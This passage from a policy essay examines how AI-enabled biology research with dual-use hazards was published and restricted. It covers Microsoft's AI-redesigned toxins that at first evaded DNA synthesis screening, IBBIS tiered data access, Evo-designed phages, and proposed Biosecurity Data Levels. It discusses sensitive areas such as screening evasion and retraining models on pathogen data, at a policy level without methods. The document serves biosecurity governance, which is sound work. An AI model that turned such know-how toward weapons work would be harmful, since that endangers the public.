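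Specialists in arms control already knew the general idea, since the Spiez organizers had asked the company to talk about it. The commentary also acknowledged that similar software was readily available, so withholding the method probably only delayed anyone who wanted to reproduce it. The commentary's main contribution was to show that an ordinary drug company could easily generate toxic molecules, which was useful to both regulators and attackers.

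The authors could have briefed governments privately, and Spiez was well placed to arrange it. That might have drawn much of the official interest without the headlines. But governments were only part of the intended audience. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press release from one co-author's university, called the commentary a "wake-up call" for people using AI to discover drugs. Nobody could have briefed all of them privately. A public warning that left out the experiment might have reached some of them, but it would probably have attracted much less notice.

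Taking the text down after the journal had released it would have been a poor remedy. Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke at the same National Academies session about his experience with a large preprint server, said that online material is copied immediately and that removing it can draw attention to it. He thought leaving risky content up was sometimes safer.

### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW held its first global conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024. It then set up the expert group, which began work in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's 15 members came from universities, industry and the OPCW's scientific board. At the treaty conference late that year, the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) welcomed this work and noted that AI could also help with peaceful chemistry and verification. Ghionis urged member states to fund workshops where the OPCW and outside researchers could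 examine specific technical questions.

The group made 16 recommendations in its report, published in March 2026. It acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought the organization could contribute to certification standards. It wanted staff to keep a list of companies that sell chemical planning software, paying special attention to those that don't verify their users, and to draw up warning signs of misuse that national authorities could look for.

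The recommendation most relevant to publication is that the OPCW should build partnerships with scientific journals, AI developers and chemists to encourage discussion and raise awareness of the treaty. These partnerships would not give the OPCW a say over manuscripts. A company in Ekins's position might find it easier to get advice, but it would still decide with a journal editor what to publish.

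Another recommendation is that the OPCW consider an experiment like the one in 2022. Its staff would explore using AI to map chemicals similar to known warfare agents and to look for ways of making such agents from uncontrolled ingredients. The aim is to find gaps in the inspection system before an attacker does. That is reasonable, but the results would be more sensitive than the company's list because they would show which gaps an attacker could use.

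The recommendation doesn't specify who could see those results. If the OPCW kept them to itself, member states could not use them to improve their own detectors and controls. If it shared them with every member, any government with a hidden weapons programme would receive them too, which is also the difficulty with Enemark's plan for the flu papers.

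## Microsoft's redesigned toxins and tiered access to the data

Scientists at Microsoft had already looked for gaps in the screening of DNA orders before attackers could find them, as the OPCW's experts proposed doing for chemical inspections. They used AI tools to redesign known toxins on a computer, and the software that DNA makers use to screen orders missed many of the designs. The scientists then had to decide who could see the results. They eventually gave the sensitive data to a nonprofit that shares it with vetted researchers. Nobody had been able to set up such a channel for the H5N1 papers in 2012.

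### Fixing the screening software

In the autumn of 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. As he recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast, he asked Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that it got past the screening of DNA orders. A researcher who wants a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it, and DNA makers were checking such orders under voluntary guidance. Wittmann generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin, and two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran them through their screening software. Nearly all of the versions passed, and nobody made any of the proteins.

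Horvitz took a report of this work to the workshop in October. A White House biosecurity official held up the report and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this", according to *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The finding soon became known as the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

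The team followed computer security practice and first told the people who could repair the flaw. Deciding whom else to tell was harder. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's history of the project, the team's rule of thumb was to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because such people were already close enough to the problem. The team saw no reason to make things easier for anyone else.

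The first repairs took only a week or two. The team then tested whether they worked for proteins other than the original toxin, generating more than 70,000 designs from a wider set of 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes the whole effort as ten months of discreet work that ended with a fix going to DNA makers worldwide. Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organizations, about the flaw and where to get the updated software.

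Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reported that one screening tool at first flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins. After most suppliers updated their software, the tools flagged 72% on average and caught nearly all of the designs that looked most hazardous. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first describes one tool and the second is an average. The 72% also sounds worse than it is, since many of the designs would probably not work as toxins, and the team mainly wanted the software to catch those that computer predictions rated most likely to work. A bigger gap, which software updates can't fix, is that some DNA makers don't screen orders at all.

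Waiting for a fix made sense for this flaw because only a few organizations maintained the screening software. It was also risky, because the design tools were free to download and anyone else who thought of the experiment could have run it during those ten months. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and chairs the industry group, told Horvitz he was glad that Microsoft had found the flaw first.

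According to Wittmann, the team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. It then spent one and a half to nearly two years working out what the paper could include. A preprint that omitted many details appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version on 2 October 2025.

### The parts of the access scheme

The flaw was largely fixed by the time of publication, which weakened the case for withholding anything. The team asked government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts for advice. Some said nobody could build defences without the information, while others said nobody should ever share it.

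Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who works on screening standards, says the team tried to replace this general argument with a narrower question about each item: if it were public, how much easier would an attacker's task be than it already was? Because the design tools were public, the answer was often "not much", and those items went into the paper. The team held back three kinds of material, and sorted them into tiers:

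- The redesigned sequences. Someone with the list would not need to set up the design tools.
- The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had flagged. Alexanian thought this would help an attacker considerably more than the sequences alone.
- The code for the whole process, which other scientists might want in order to repeat the study or build better screening.

Anyone who wants this material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva where Alexanian is technical lead. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the data, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.

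The committee starts from the assumption that an applicant should get the data, and looks for reasons to refuse. Alexanian says the team borrowed this approach from the way DNA makers check their customers. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data, and either a recognizable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. The starting assumption matters because such a committee is naturally biased towards refusal. Its members would be blamed if someone they approved misused the data, but few people would hear about a useful project they turned down.

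Successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. Its terms depend on the request and include a promise not to share the material. This promise takes the place of the technical controls that a company has over a hosted model, but it is much weaker. It deters people who have a job or a reputation to lose, which is one reason to ask about affiliation. It does not prevent theft from an approved reader's computer, and that risk grows with every reader IBBIS approves.

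The scheme also allows for *declassification*, the release of restricted material once the risk has fallen. The risk could fall if screening improved enough that the old designs no longer posed a problem, or if design tools became so easy to use that the list saved nobody any work. Microsoft does not specify who would judge this or how often. A fixed review date would help, since the data could otherwise stay restricted simply because nobody had a reason to reconsider the restriction.

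If IBBIS closes, another trusted organization is to take over. Microsoft has also given IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the data and reviewing requests permanently, modelled on the one that supports Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI. The company did not disclose the amount when it announced the scheme. These arrangements may matter more than the tiers, because the flu papers had no lasting gatekeeper.

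The scheme is less independent than it could be. IBBIS's technical lead is an author of the paper, and Microsoft, which led the study, pays IBBIS to control access to the data. Nobody has suggested that either fact has affected a decision. But a sceptic who wants to check the paper's figures has to apply to an organization with a stake in them, and Microsoft does not name the committee's members. A public log of decisions, like the one proposed for AI safety research, would at least show outsiders how often the committee refused applicants and why.

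### An imaginary request

Suppose a university biochemist has written software to recognize hazardous proteins and wants to test it on Microsoft's designs. She can read in *Science* how the team carried out its study and how well the screening tools did overall, but she needs the designs themselves to run her test.

She applies to IBBIS with her name, her university post and a description of the project. She asks for the sequences and the record of which ones existing tools flagged, so that she can compare her software with those tools. She doesn't request the code because she doesn't need it. The committee would probably confirm her university post and check whether the project fits her earlier research. The decision to release the sequences should be easy. The members might hesitate to share the record of flags and ask whether she could do without it, for example by sending her results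 to IBBIS for staff to compare.

If the committee approves, she signs the non-disclosure agreement and receives the files. If a doctoral student then joins the project and needs the data, or a colleague abroad asks for a copy, she presumably can't forward the files, and each of them would need their own permission. If the colleague's country treats the data as controlled technology, somebody may also need an export licence, as with the H5N1 papers. Microsoft does not mention export licensing in describing the scheme.

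When she writes a paper, she can report her software's overall score but can't publish the designs it missed, and reviewers who want to check the score must also apply to IBBIS. The restriction on the first study's data therefore extends to later studies that use it. The original team has already placed a similar restriction on its own later work. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, in another journal. They kept its supplementary data out of public view and directed readers to IBBIS.

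How long she waits for a decision could also matter. The team's accounts don't include IBBIS's processing times, but other schemes give a rough idea. FITBIR's *Access Data*, the instructions for a US government collection of brain-injury records, gives an estimate of about 10 business days. Biohub, a research organization that restricts some uses of its AI models for biology, says in its *Request for Research Access* that a review may take up to 30 days. A month's wait is tolerable for someone planning a long project but awkward for a peer reviewer whose report is due in three weeks.

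IBBIS might handle a request like hers better by running her software on its own computers and sending back the score. She wants to know how the software performs, and she doesn't strictly need the sequences for that. Unlike most discoveries, a set of test cases can be useful to people who can't see it. IBBIS would need more staff and computing to offer this service, and it wouldn't satisfy a scientist who wanted to study the designs.

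### What *Science* agreed to

The journal had more leverage than it had in 2012, because it could reject the paper for revealing too little. The team left sensitive details out of the manuscript it submitted and explained why. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected this first version because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The team's own account is milder. According to Microsoft Research, Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. The two accounts could both be true, since an editor may reject a paper for omitting details and still consider a new version.

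Either way, the reviewers had identified a conflict. Readers can trust a result more if other people can repeat it, but anyone who can repeat this study can also redesign toxins. Horvitz told the newspaper that the team was trying to prevent replication by the wrong people.

The team proposed the access scheme in response to the reviewers. It took the proposal to IBBIS, refined it there, and offered it to *Science* in place of full disclosure, which the editors accepted. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. Unlike Bruce Alberts in 2012, the editors were offered a mechanism for selective sharing that was already funded and that they didn't have to build or run themselves.

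The arrangement seems to have made the paper more open than the preprint. Alexanian says that the team put a lot of information back into the paper between December 2024 and October 2025, probably partly because reviewers pressed for it and partly because the most sensitive items could be kept somewhere safer. She also reports that scientists who had signed voluntary commitments on responsible protein design found even the preprint more persuasive than earlier warnings, because it contained data. Many papers about AI and biological risk had included little data, often for fear of revealing too much.

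*Science* had published papers without public data before the Microsoft case. *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, from STM, the trade association of academic publishers, describes an analysis of 2,680 articles that *Science* published between 2021 and 2024. All of them had a data availability statement, but only 69% shared data online or in supplementary files. The Microsoft case was new because an outside body, with written terms and its own funding, would decide who could see the withheld data.

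Journals can enforce this only on people who want to publish in them. At the 2025 National Academies workshop where Ekins also spoke, Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pointed out that many developers of AI tools for biology don't care about journals and just post their results on a website. If Microsoft had done that, no editor could have asked it to add or remove details.

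### Disagreement among the reviewers

Diggans described the long argument over the Microsoft study at the same workshop, whose proceedings were published as the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said that the people who reviewed the draft for hazards had widely varying opinions, which tended to follow each person's general tolerance for risk. He added that the most cautious reviewers had an outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

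This second problem gets worse as authors consult more people. A team that consults widely to be responsible may end up publishing only what its most anxious adviser will accept. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a passage, and a single objection is enough to remove it. With ten reviewers, the passage has about a 35% chance of surviving. With twenty, the chance falls to about 12%, even though no individual reviewer is more cautious.

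There is an argument for giving cautious people extra weight. One participant noted that people can keep revisiting a decision to withhold something but can never reverse a decision to publish it. This is a reason to require more agreement before publishing, but a veto for each reviewer goes further than that. The argument also assumes that somebody will revisit the decision to withhold.

Diggans wanted the field to agree on a vocabulary and a set of categories for hazardous information, so that reviewers would have to defend a classification instead of reporting a feeling. At Nick Sofroniew's start-up, EvolutionaryScale, outside experts agreed fairly readily on whether to release an AI model of proteins, after the company told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. But such instructions may produce agreement by excluding the hardest part of the question.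 Much of the worry about the Microsoft data concerns what people could do with it as design tools improve, which is hypothetical.

Nobody knew whether the redesigned toxins were toxic, though knowing might have settled some of the reviewers' disagreements. Diggans told the workshop that you can't make the proteins in a laboratory "and see if they're excellent weapons". Héctor García Martín, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggested that government facilities could run risky experiments like this under strict controls. That would produce better evidence, but also a list of redesigned toxins known to work, which would be far more dangerous than anything IBBIS now holds.

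Outside scientists made the same point when the paper appeared. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk serious but said that turning a computer-generated sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that many of the designs might be impractical to make.

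Wittmann and a group of scientists from outside the original team partly got round the problem by testing harmless proteins in place of toxins. The follow-up paper by Wittmann and colleagues describes the results as somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep working and escape the updated screening. This is more evidence than the reviewers had when they were deciding what to remove, but it is indirect, because a harmless protein may not behave like a toxin, and it applies only to the tools that the group tried.

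Diggans told Microsoft Research that he would like someone to repeat the study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old. On that schedule, three more rounds would have finished before the authors agreed on how to publish the first.

*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, describes a consortium that maintains a shared definition of hazardous sequences. Its members have already had to respond to at least one other study like Microsoft's. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements for such cases and is setting up a permanent working group to link the people who find flaws with those who maintain the software. These measures should speed up repairs, which were already the quick part of the process in Microsoft's case, but they don't address what the public is allowed to read afterwards.

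### Poorly funded researchers and state programmes

A rule that favours recognizable institutions favours researchers who already have advantages. A scientist at a famous university can prove who she is with a link to her department's website, and has lawyers to read the agreement. Someone at a small college in a poor country may have neither, and a committee of experts is less likely to have heard of the college. IBBIS is willing to consider explanations from people without an affiliation, which softens the rule, but those applicants still have to make a case that others don't.

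At the workshop, Valda Vinson, one of the *Science* editors whom Microsoft credits with accepting the scheme, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design such controls. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes equitable access one of its two central principles. It argues that letting people use a tool over the internet, with oversight, can widen access. A laboratory without powerful computers may well be better off with a hosted tool than with a file it can't run. Restricting data brings no similar benefit unless IBBIS or someone else provides a testing service.

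Microsoft could afford to endow an organization to control access to its data, but a university group that found a similar flaw could not, and might have to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that schemes like this would cost a lot, that independent academics and small start-ups didn't have the resources, and that governments would need to pay. Depositing data with IBBIS would be cheaper for others than setting up their own schemes. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was discussing a similar process with other holders of hazardous data.

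It is hard to say how much the restrictions have hindered anyone so far, because the team's published accounts, including the follow-up paper of July 2026, nine months after the scheme opened, give no figures for requests made, granted or refused. If there were only a handful of requests and nearly all succeeded, that would suggest that few people want the data and that the rules do little harm. If many were refused, especially from applicants in poorer countries, that would be a reason to change the rules. Alexanian said at the start that she hoped a number of people would get access, and that those who failed would tell IBBIS why. Publishing annual totals, with waiting times and applicants' countries, would reveal nothing hazardous.

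The scheme may also be aimed at the wrong people. When the paper came out, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, objected that so much attention to software flaws could distract from a larger threat, the possibility that governments are running secret biological weapons programmes. A government has its own scientists and can run the same free design tools. It may also have its own equipment for making DNA, in which case screening by commercial suppliers wouldn't affect it. If it wanted Microsoft's data, it could arrange for a scientist at a respectable university to apply. The committee can verify that an applicant has a real job and a plausible project, but it can't verify that she isn't requesting the files for someone else.

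Endy is right that the scheme can do little about states. It was more plausibly aimed at individuals and small groups, who have less expertise and depend on commercial DNA makers. One workshop participant thought such people were also more likely to be deterred by oversight and access controls. A finished list of designs would save them work, and having to give a name and an employer to a committee is a serious obstacle for them. Endy's objection is stronger on priorities, since officials and experts have limited time and this one paper took up a good deal of it. But most of that time went on arguing about what to publish, and the same people would not necessarily have used it to find secret weapons programmes.

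## AI-designed phage genomes and grading biological data before release

In September 2025, shortly before Microsoft's toxin study appeared, scientists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute in California posted a preprint about whole viruses they had designed with AI. The first author was Samuel King, a Stanford doctoral student. The viruses were *bacteriophages*, or phages, which infect only bacteria. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team used Evo, a *genome language model*, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text and can then write new sequences.

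The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo generated 700,000 candidate genomes. Researchers made and tested 285, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025). All were variations on ΦX174, a phage that biologists have studied for almost a century. Mixtures of the new phages could kill bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174. Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at Waikato University, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of the working phages had acquired mutations, so natural evolution may have helped finish the designs.

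### What the team released

*Science* published the study on 6 August 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint. By then the researchers had already settled the question of release themselves, and the editors had little left to decide. Evo was open source, and others had already adapted it for new tasks, as Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* noted. The versions adapted for this family of phages also have public pages, headed *Evo 2* and *Evo 1*. In 2012, by contrast, two journals held the H5N1 manuscripts while governments argued about them.

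Publishing the phages was easy to defend because they can't infect people. As a precaution, the team also used harmless bacteria, worked in dedicated safety cabinets and kept the equipment inside the containment area. The working phages grew on the intended strain of *E. coli* and one related strain, but not on six others.

The most important safeguard was that Evo's developers left out of its training data all viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses* reported that the team then tested whether the models could come up with such viruses anyway, and they did not.

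Arc Institute overstated the protection against intentional misuse when it wrote that these exclusions prevent "both accidental and intentional misuse for pathogen design". Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, health security experts at Johns Hopkins University, commented on the study in the same issue of *Science*. They called the exclusion commendable but warned that further training on pathogen data could partly undo it, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They considered it an open question how easy that would be and how much ability it would restore. Shevlane had wanted modification controls for this reason, but developers lose those controls once they release an open model.

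Most of the biosecurity researchers who responded praised the team but worried about future teams. Hanke told The New York Times that the scientists had acted without guidance from anyone. Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology safeguards, told Scientific American that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill". Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* (2026) quoted Inglesby and Hanke, who wrote that AI could now compose viral genomes but that the governance needed to steer this safely did not exist.

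Others found the result less alarming. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, told the Science Media Centre that the risk was lower than with ordinary language models, because few designs work and somebody has to test each one in a laboratory. King told Live Science that anyone hoping to build a deadly virus would probably find older methods easier. James Diggans, of the DNA maker Twist, said that synthesis screening works better on a whole genome than on a short sequence, because there is more to compare.

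García Ojalvo's point about the success rate is less reassuring than it seems, because about one design in eighteen worked and a single academic team managed to test them all. The need for testing is a better reason for calm. The phage team could look for clear spots in dishes of harmless bacteria, whereas testing a virus that infects people would be much harder and more dangerous. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* reasonably concludes that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, but that the open release of Evo 2 makes it harder to control how people use the model.

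### Results as training data

The phage team tried to limit what its model could do by restricting its training data. If that works, it is also a reason to be careful about publishing other results, because any public result can become training data.

In the flu, toxic-molecule and DNA-screening cases, people asked what a reader could do with the finding. A large table of measurements may be useless to any human reader but still useful for training a model when a developer combines it with many similar tables. The phage experiments produced this kind of data, recording whether each of 285 genomes worked. A later model could learn from both the failures and the successes. With phages this is harmless and would probably help medicine. A similar record for a virus that infects people could help a model design more dangerous viruses, even if no single entry was hazardous.

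There is some evidence that withholding viral data from training limits what a model can do with viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how ESM3, a protein model whose developers removed viral proteins from its training data, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, trained without the viruses that infect eukaryotes, made poor predictions about viruses that infect people. When some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 the kind of data it had missed, its predictions improved.

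These experiments support the claim that a model trained without data on a subject is worse at that subject. They provide less evidence about how much any one new dataset would add to what is already available, which anyone deciding whether to publish it needs to know.

Another reason to control data is that good biological data are hard to produce. Code is free to copy and many people can rent computing power, but producing such data takes laboratories, money and expertise. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Where data are scarce, whoever controls new data has some influence over what later models can do.

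### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose grading data on pathogens before release. They published the proposal in *Science* on 5 February 2026 and three days later posted a workshop paper that sets out the controls. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) trace the idea to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. At that meeting, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to make weapons.

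The proposal has five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so data from a level 3 laboratory need not be BDL-3. The level assigned to data depends on what an AI system could learn from it. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main security measures |
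|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which includes most biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Activity logs, download limits, a stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
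| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use | A secure computing environment, closer monitoring of users |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Pre-screening | The same environment, with facial recognition and fuller records |

The phage genomes would be BDL-0 because phages don't infect eukaryotes, so this scheme would not have restricted the study that prompted much of the worry. The same work on an animal virus would start at BDL-1. That level includes predicted protein structures, so the rules could cover an AI output before anyone had made anything physical.

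For the two highest levels, scientists would use a *trusted research environment*, a secured computer system in which they run their programs on the data without downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY, which lets them analyse patients' records in England without taking copies.

This restores the part of Shevlane's structured access that most discoveries lose, because a scientist can train or test a model on data without holding a copy. A trained model retains some information from its training data, though, so Bloomfield and colleagues would stop researchers from exporting models trained on the most hazardous data, and scientists could use those models only inside the environment. Existing environments have mostly handled statistics on health records, and training a large AI model in one would take far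 more computing power.

### Classifying newly created data

The levels would apply only to new data. The scientist in charge of a project would choose a level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

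Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create the board and make it separate from the NIH, which funds much of the research it oversees. The rules would also bind companies, whereas many earlier US policies covered only institutions with government grants. They suggest that the NIH and similar agencies elsewhere write a first version if Congress is slow.

Grading a project in advance would avoid the kind of late review that the H5N1 papers received, but experiments can surprise the people who run them, as Fouchier's did. A project that began at BDL-2 could produce BDL-4 data, so the rules would need a quick way to raise the level during the project.

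The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because this wording leaves too much to local opinion, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They acknowledge that the levels are preliminary and expect the board to replace the general descriptions with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those lists exist, two committees could easily give the same dataset different levels.

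### The precedent of human genetic data

Scientists already accept restrictions on human genetic data. The NIH generally requires the researchers it funds to protect the privacy of people whose data they hold. A data-access committee of agency employees considers each request to use such data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, reports that the *Science* version of the proposal cites All of Us, the NIH's large health study, and OpenSAFELY as evidence that tiered access is feasible and familiar.

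Some NIH committees take months to answer, and scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at lines of research that the committee dislikes. Appealing a decision is difficult or impossible. The BDL proposal includes deadlines and appeals in response to these problems.

Privacy rules protect the people in the data, while the BDL rules would protect everyone else from its misuse, so the comparison fails on this point. The people at risk from a misused virus dataset have no connection with the study, so they can't consent to it or withdraw from it.

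Researchers can replace patients' names in a health database with codes and still use the data, because they rarely need to know who the patients are. With a virus, however, the information about what makes it spread or cause disease is often the reason for the study, so removing that information for safety may leave the data with little value.

Checking results before they leave a secure environment is also harder for virus data than for health records. With health records, staff mainly look for details that could identify a person. An average over thousands of patients is usually safe, but an average over thousands of virus variants may reveal a general rule, which could be more useful to an attacker than any single measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues want to add biosecurity checks at this stage, but reviewers would need to know enough biology to recognize a dangerous generalization.

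A privacy committee can compare a project with what the participants agreed to, but a biosecurity committee has to guess whether an applicant might help to cause a catastrophe. Almost every applicant will be honest, so its members may never see a real attacker and will have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that the levels could slow the response to a new disease. The same Virginia academic examined this risk in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose their vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

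Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this, and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But it would be hard to lift them in time. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and an expert panel would have had to recognize the emergency before it was obvious. An automatic exception would work better than a panel's decision. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases, and return if the cluster did not become an outbreak, though an occasional false alarm would release data permanently.

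Outside emergencies, the loss to open science would be more gradual. Other scientists find errors and new uses in data that they can freely inspect, and having to apply for access discourages some of them. Restricted release could also hurt researchers' careers. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, observes that they took years to start rewarding openly shared software and are unlikely to give similar credit for a restricted release. That remark was about AI tools, which NTI's managed-access framework covers, but it seems just as true of datasets.

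Supporters of grading data can reply that it might allow more openness elsewhere. If the data needed to retrain a model for harm were hard to get, developers could release the model with less worry. Bloomfield and colleagues make this argument. It fits Evo well, because the main doubt about Evo's safeguard is whether somebody could supply the missing data.

That data is largely available already. Public databases hold many viral genomes, people everywhere have copies, and no rule could recall them, so the proposal does not restrict existing data. It assumes that the most dangerous abilities will require *functional data*, meaning measurements of what a virus does as well as its sequence, and that much of this data does not exist yet.

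The phage study casts doubt on that assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a case in which a model worked from sequences without functional data, and they accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalize well from sequences alone. The important data would then be in BDL-1, the least protected of the restricted levels, and much of it would be public. Allison Berke of RAND, one of the proposal's main authors, told Scientific American that it was unclear how training data translate into ability. A model might need data on a particular dangerous virus, or it might extrapolate from a general collection of genomes, which would be harder to guard against. Yassif, of NTI, also considers it unresolved whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover broader sets of biological data.

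Success with one tiny, very well-studied phage doesn't settle how important functional data is. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who also worked on the proposal, told The New York Times that the new viruses were very similar to natural ones, and that more experiments were needed to learn whether Evo does as well with other groups of viruses. If Evo does much worse with complex viruses, functional data may be as important as the proposal assumes.

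Automated laboratories create a different problem because someone has to classify their output. Spending one minute on each of Evo's 700,000 candidate genomes would take one person about six years of full-time work. The proposal avoids most of this work by grading whole projects in advance instead of individual results. But that requires knowing what a project will study, and an autonomous discovery system might move from a harmless question to a restricted one overnight without a scientist deciding to.

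Software could do some of the sorting if the board wrote its rules in terms of virus families and quantities of data. A program could then apply the rules as results came in and stop the machines when a project approached a higher level. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest automated risk scores for similar purposes, but warn that false alarms could block legitimate work. Such a program would be least reliable for the outputs that matter most, because a new design may not resemble anything on a list. Hanke raised this problem with The New York Times, asking, "What is the risk of what I've never seen before?"

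Finally, a national rule would have limited reach. A dataset posted in one country is available everywhere, and researchers could move restricted work to the countries with the weakest rules. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. That could be slow, as the attempt to share the H5N1 details among a few governments suggests.

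### Progress towards adoption in 2026

In December 2025, before the proposal was published, its senior author, Johns Hopkins researcher Pannu (2025), asked Congress to have the White House science office formalize a targeted framework for biological data controls. In August 2026, Scientific American still described the levels as a recommendation from Bloomfield and colleagues. The federal research policy announced in late July did not specifically address AI-driven research, according to Axios.

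Some developers already make comparable choices voluntarily, as those of ESM3 and Evo 2 did when they left out viral data. Each developer decides alone what to exclude, and the exclusion doesn't stop anyone else from training a model on the same data.

Berke told Scientific American that US lawmakers seemed to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what AI can do in biology before they acted. Delay harms this proposal more than most regulation because the levels would cover only data created after the rules took effect. Any data that laboratories published before then would be permanently exempt.

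## US rules of 2026 on designs that exist only on a computer

In 2026 the US government issued two policies that affect biological designs made with AI. One, dated 20 July, stops federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The other, dated 5 November, restricts where federally funded scientists may buy synthetic DNA. Neither does much to restrict designs that exist only as files. In most cases a scientist may have an AI model design a new virus and post the sequence online without asking a federal reviewer. The checks begin when somebody asks for federal money to make the virus or orders its DNA.

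### The ban on funding

Both policies carry out Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced the agency's first steps that month, and in June the agency moved to end or suspend projects it considered dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's short definition of such research at the time covered work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), a notice to its scientists.

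The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a longer definition. It counts work on a biological agent as *dangerous gain-of-function research* if the work aims at, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
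- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it
- helping it resist drugs or other protection, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

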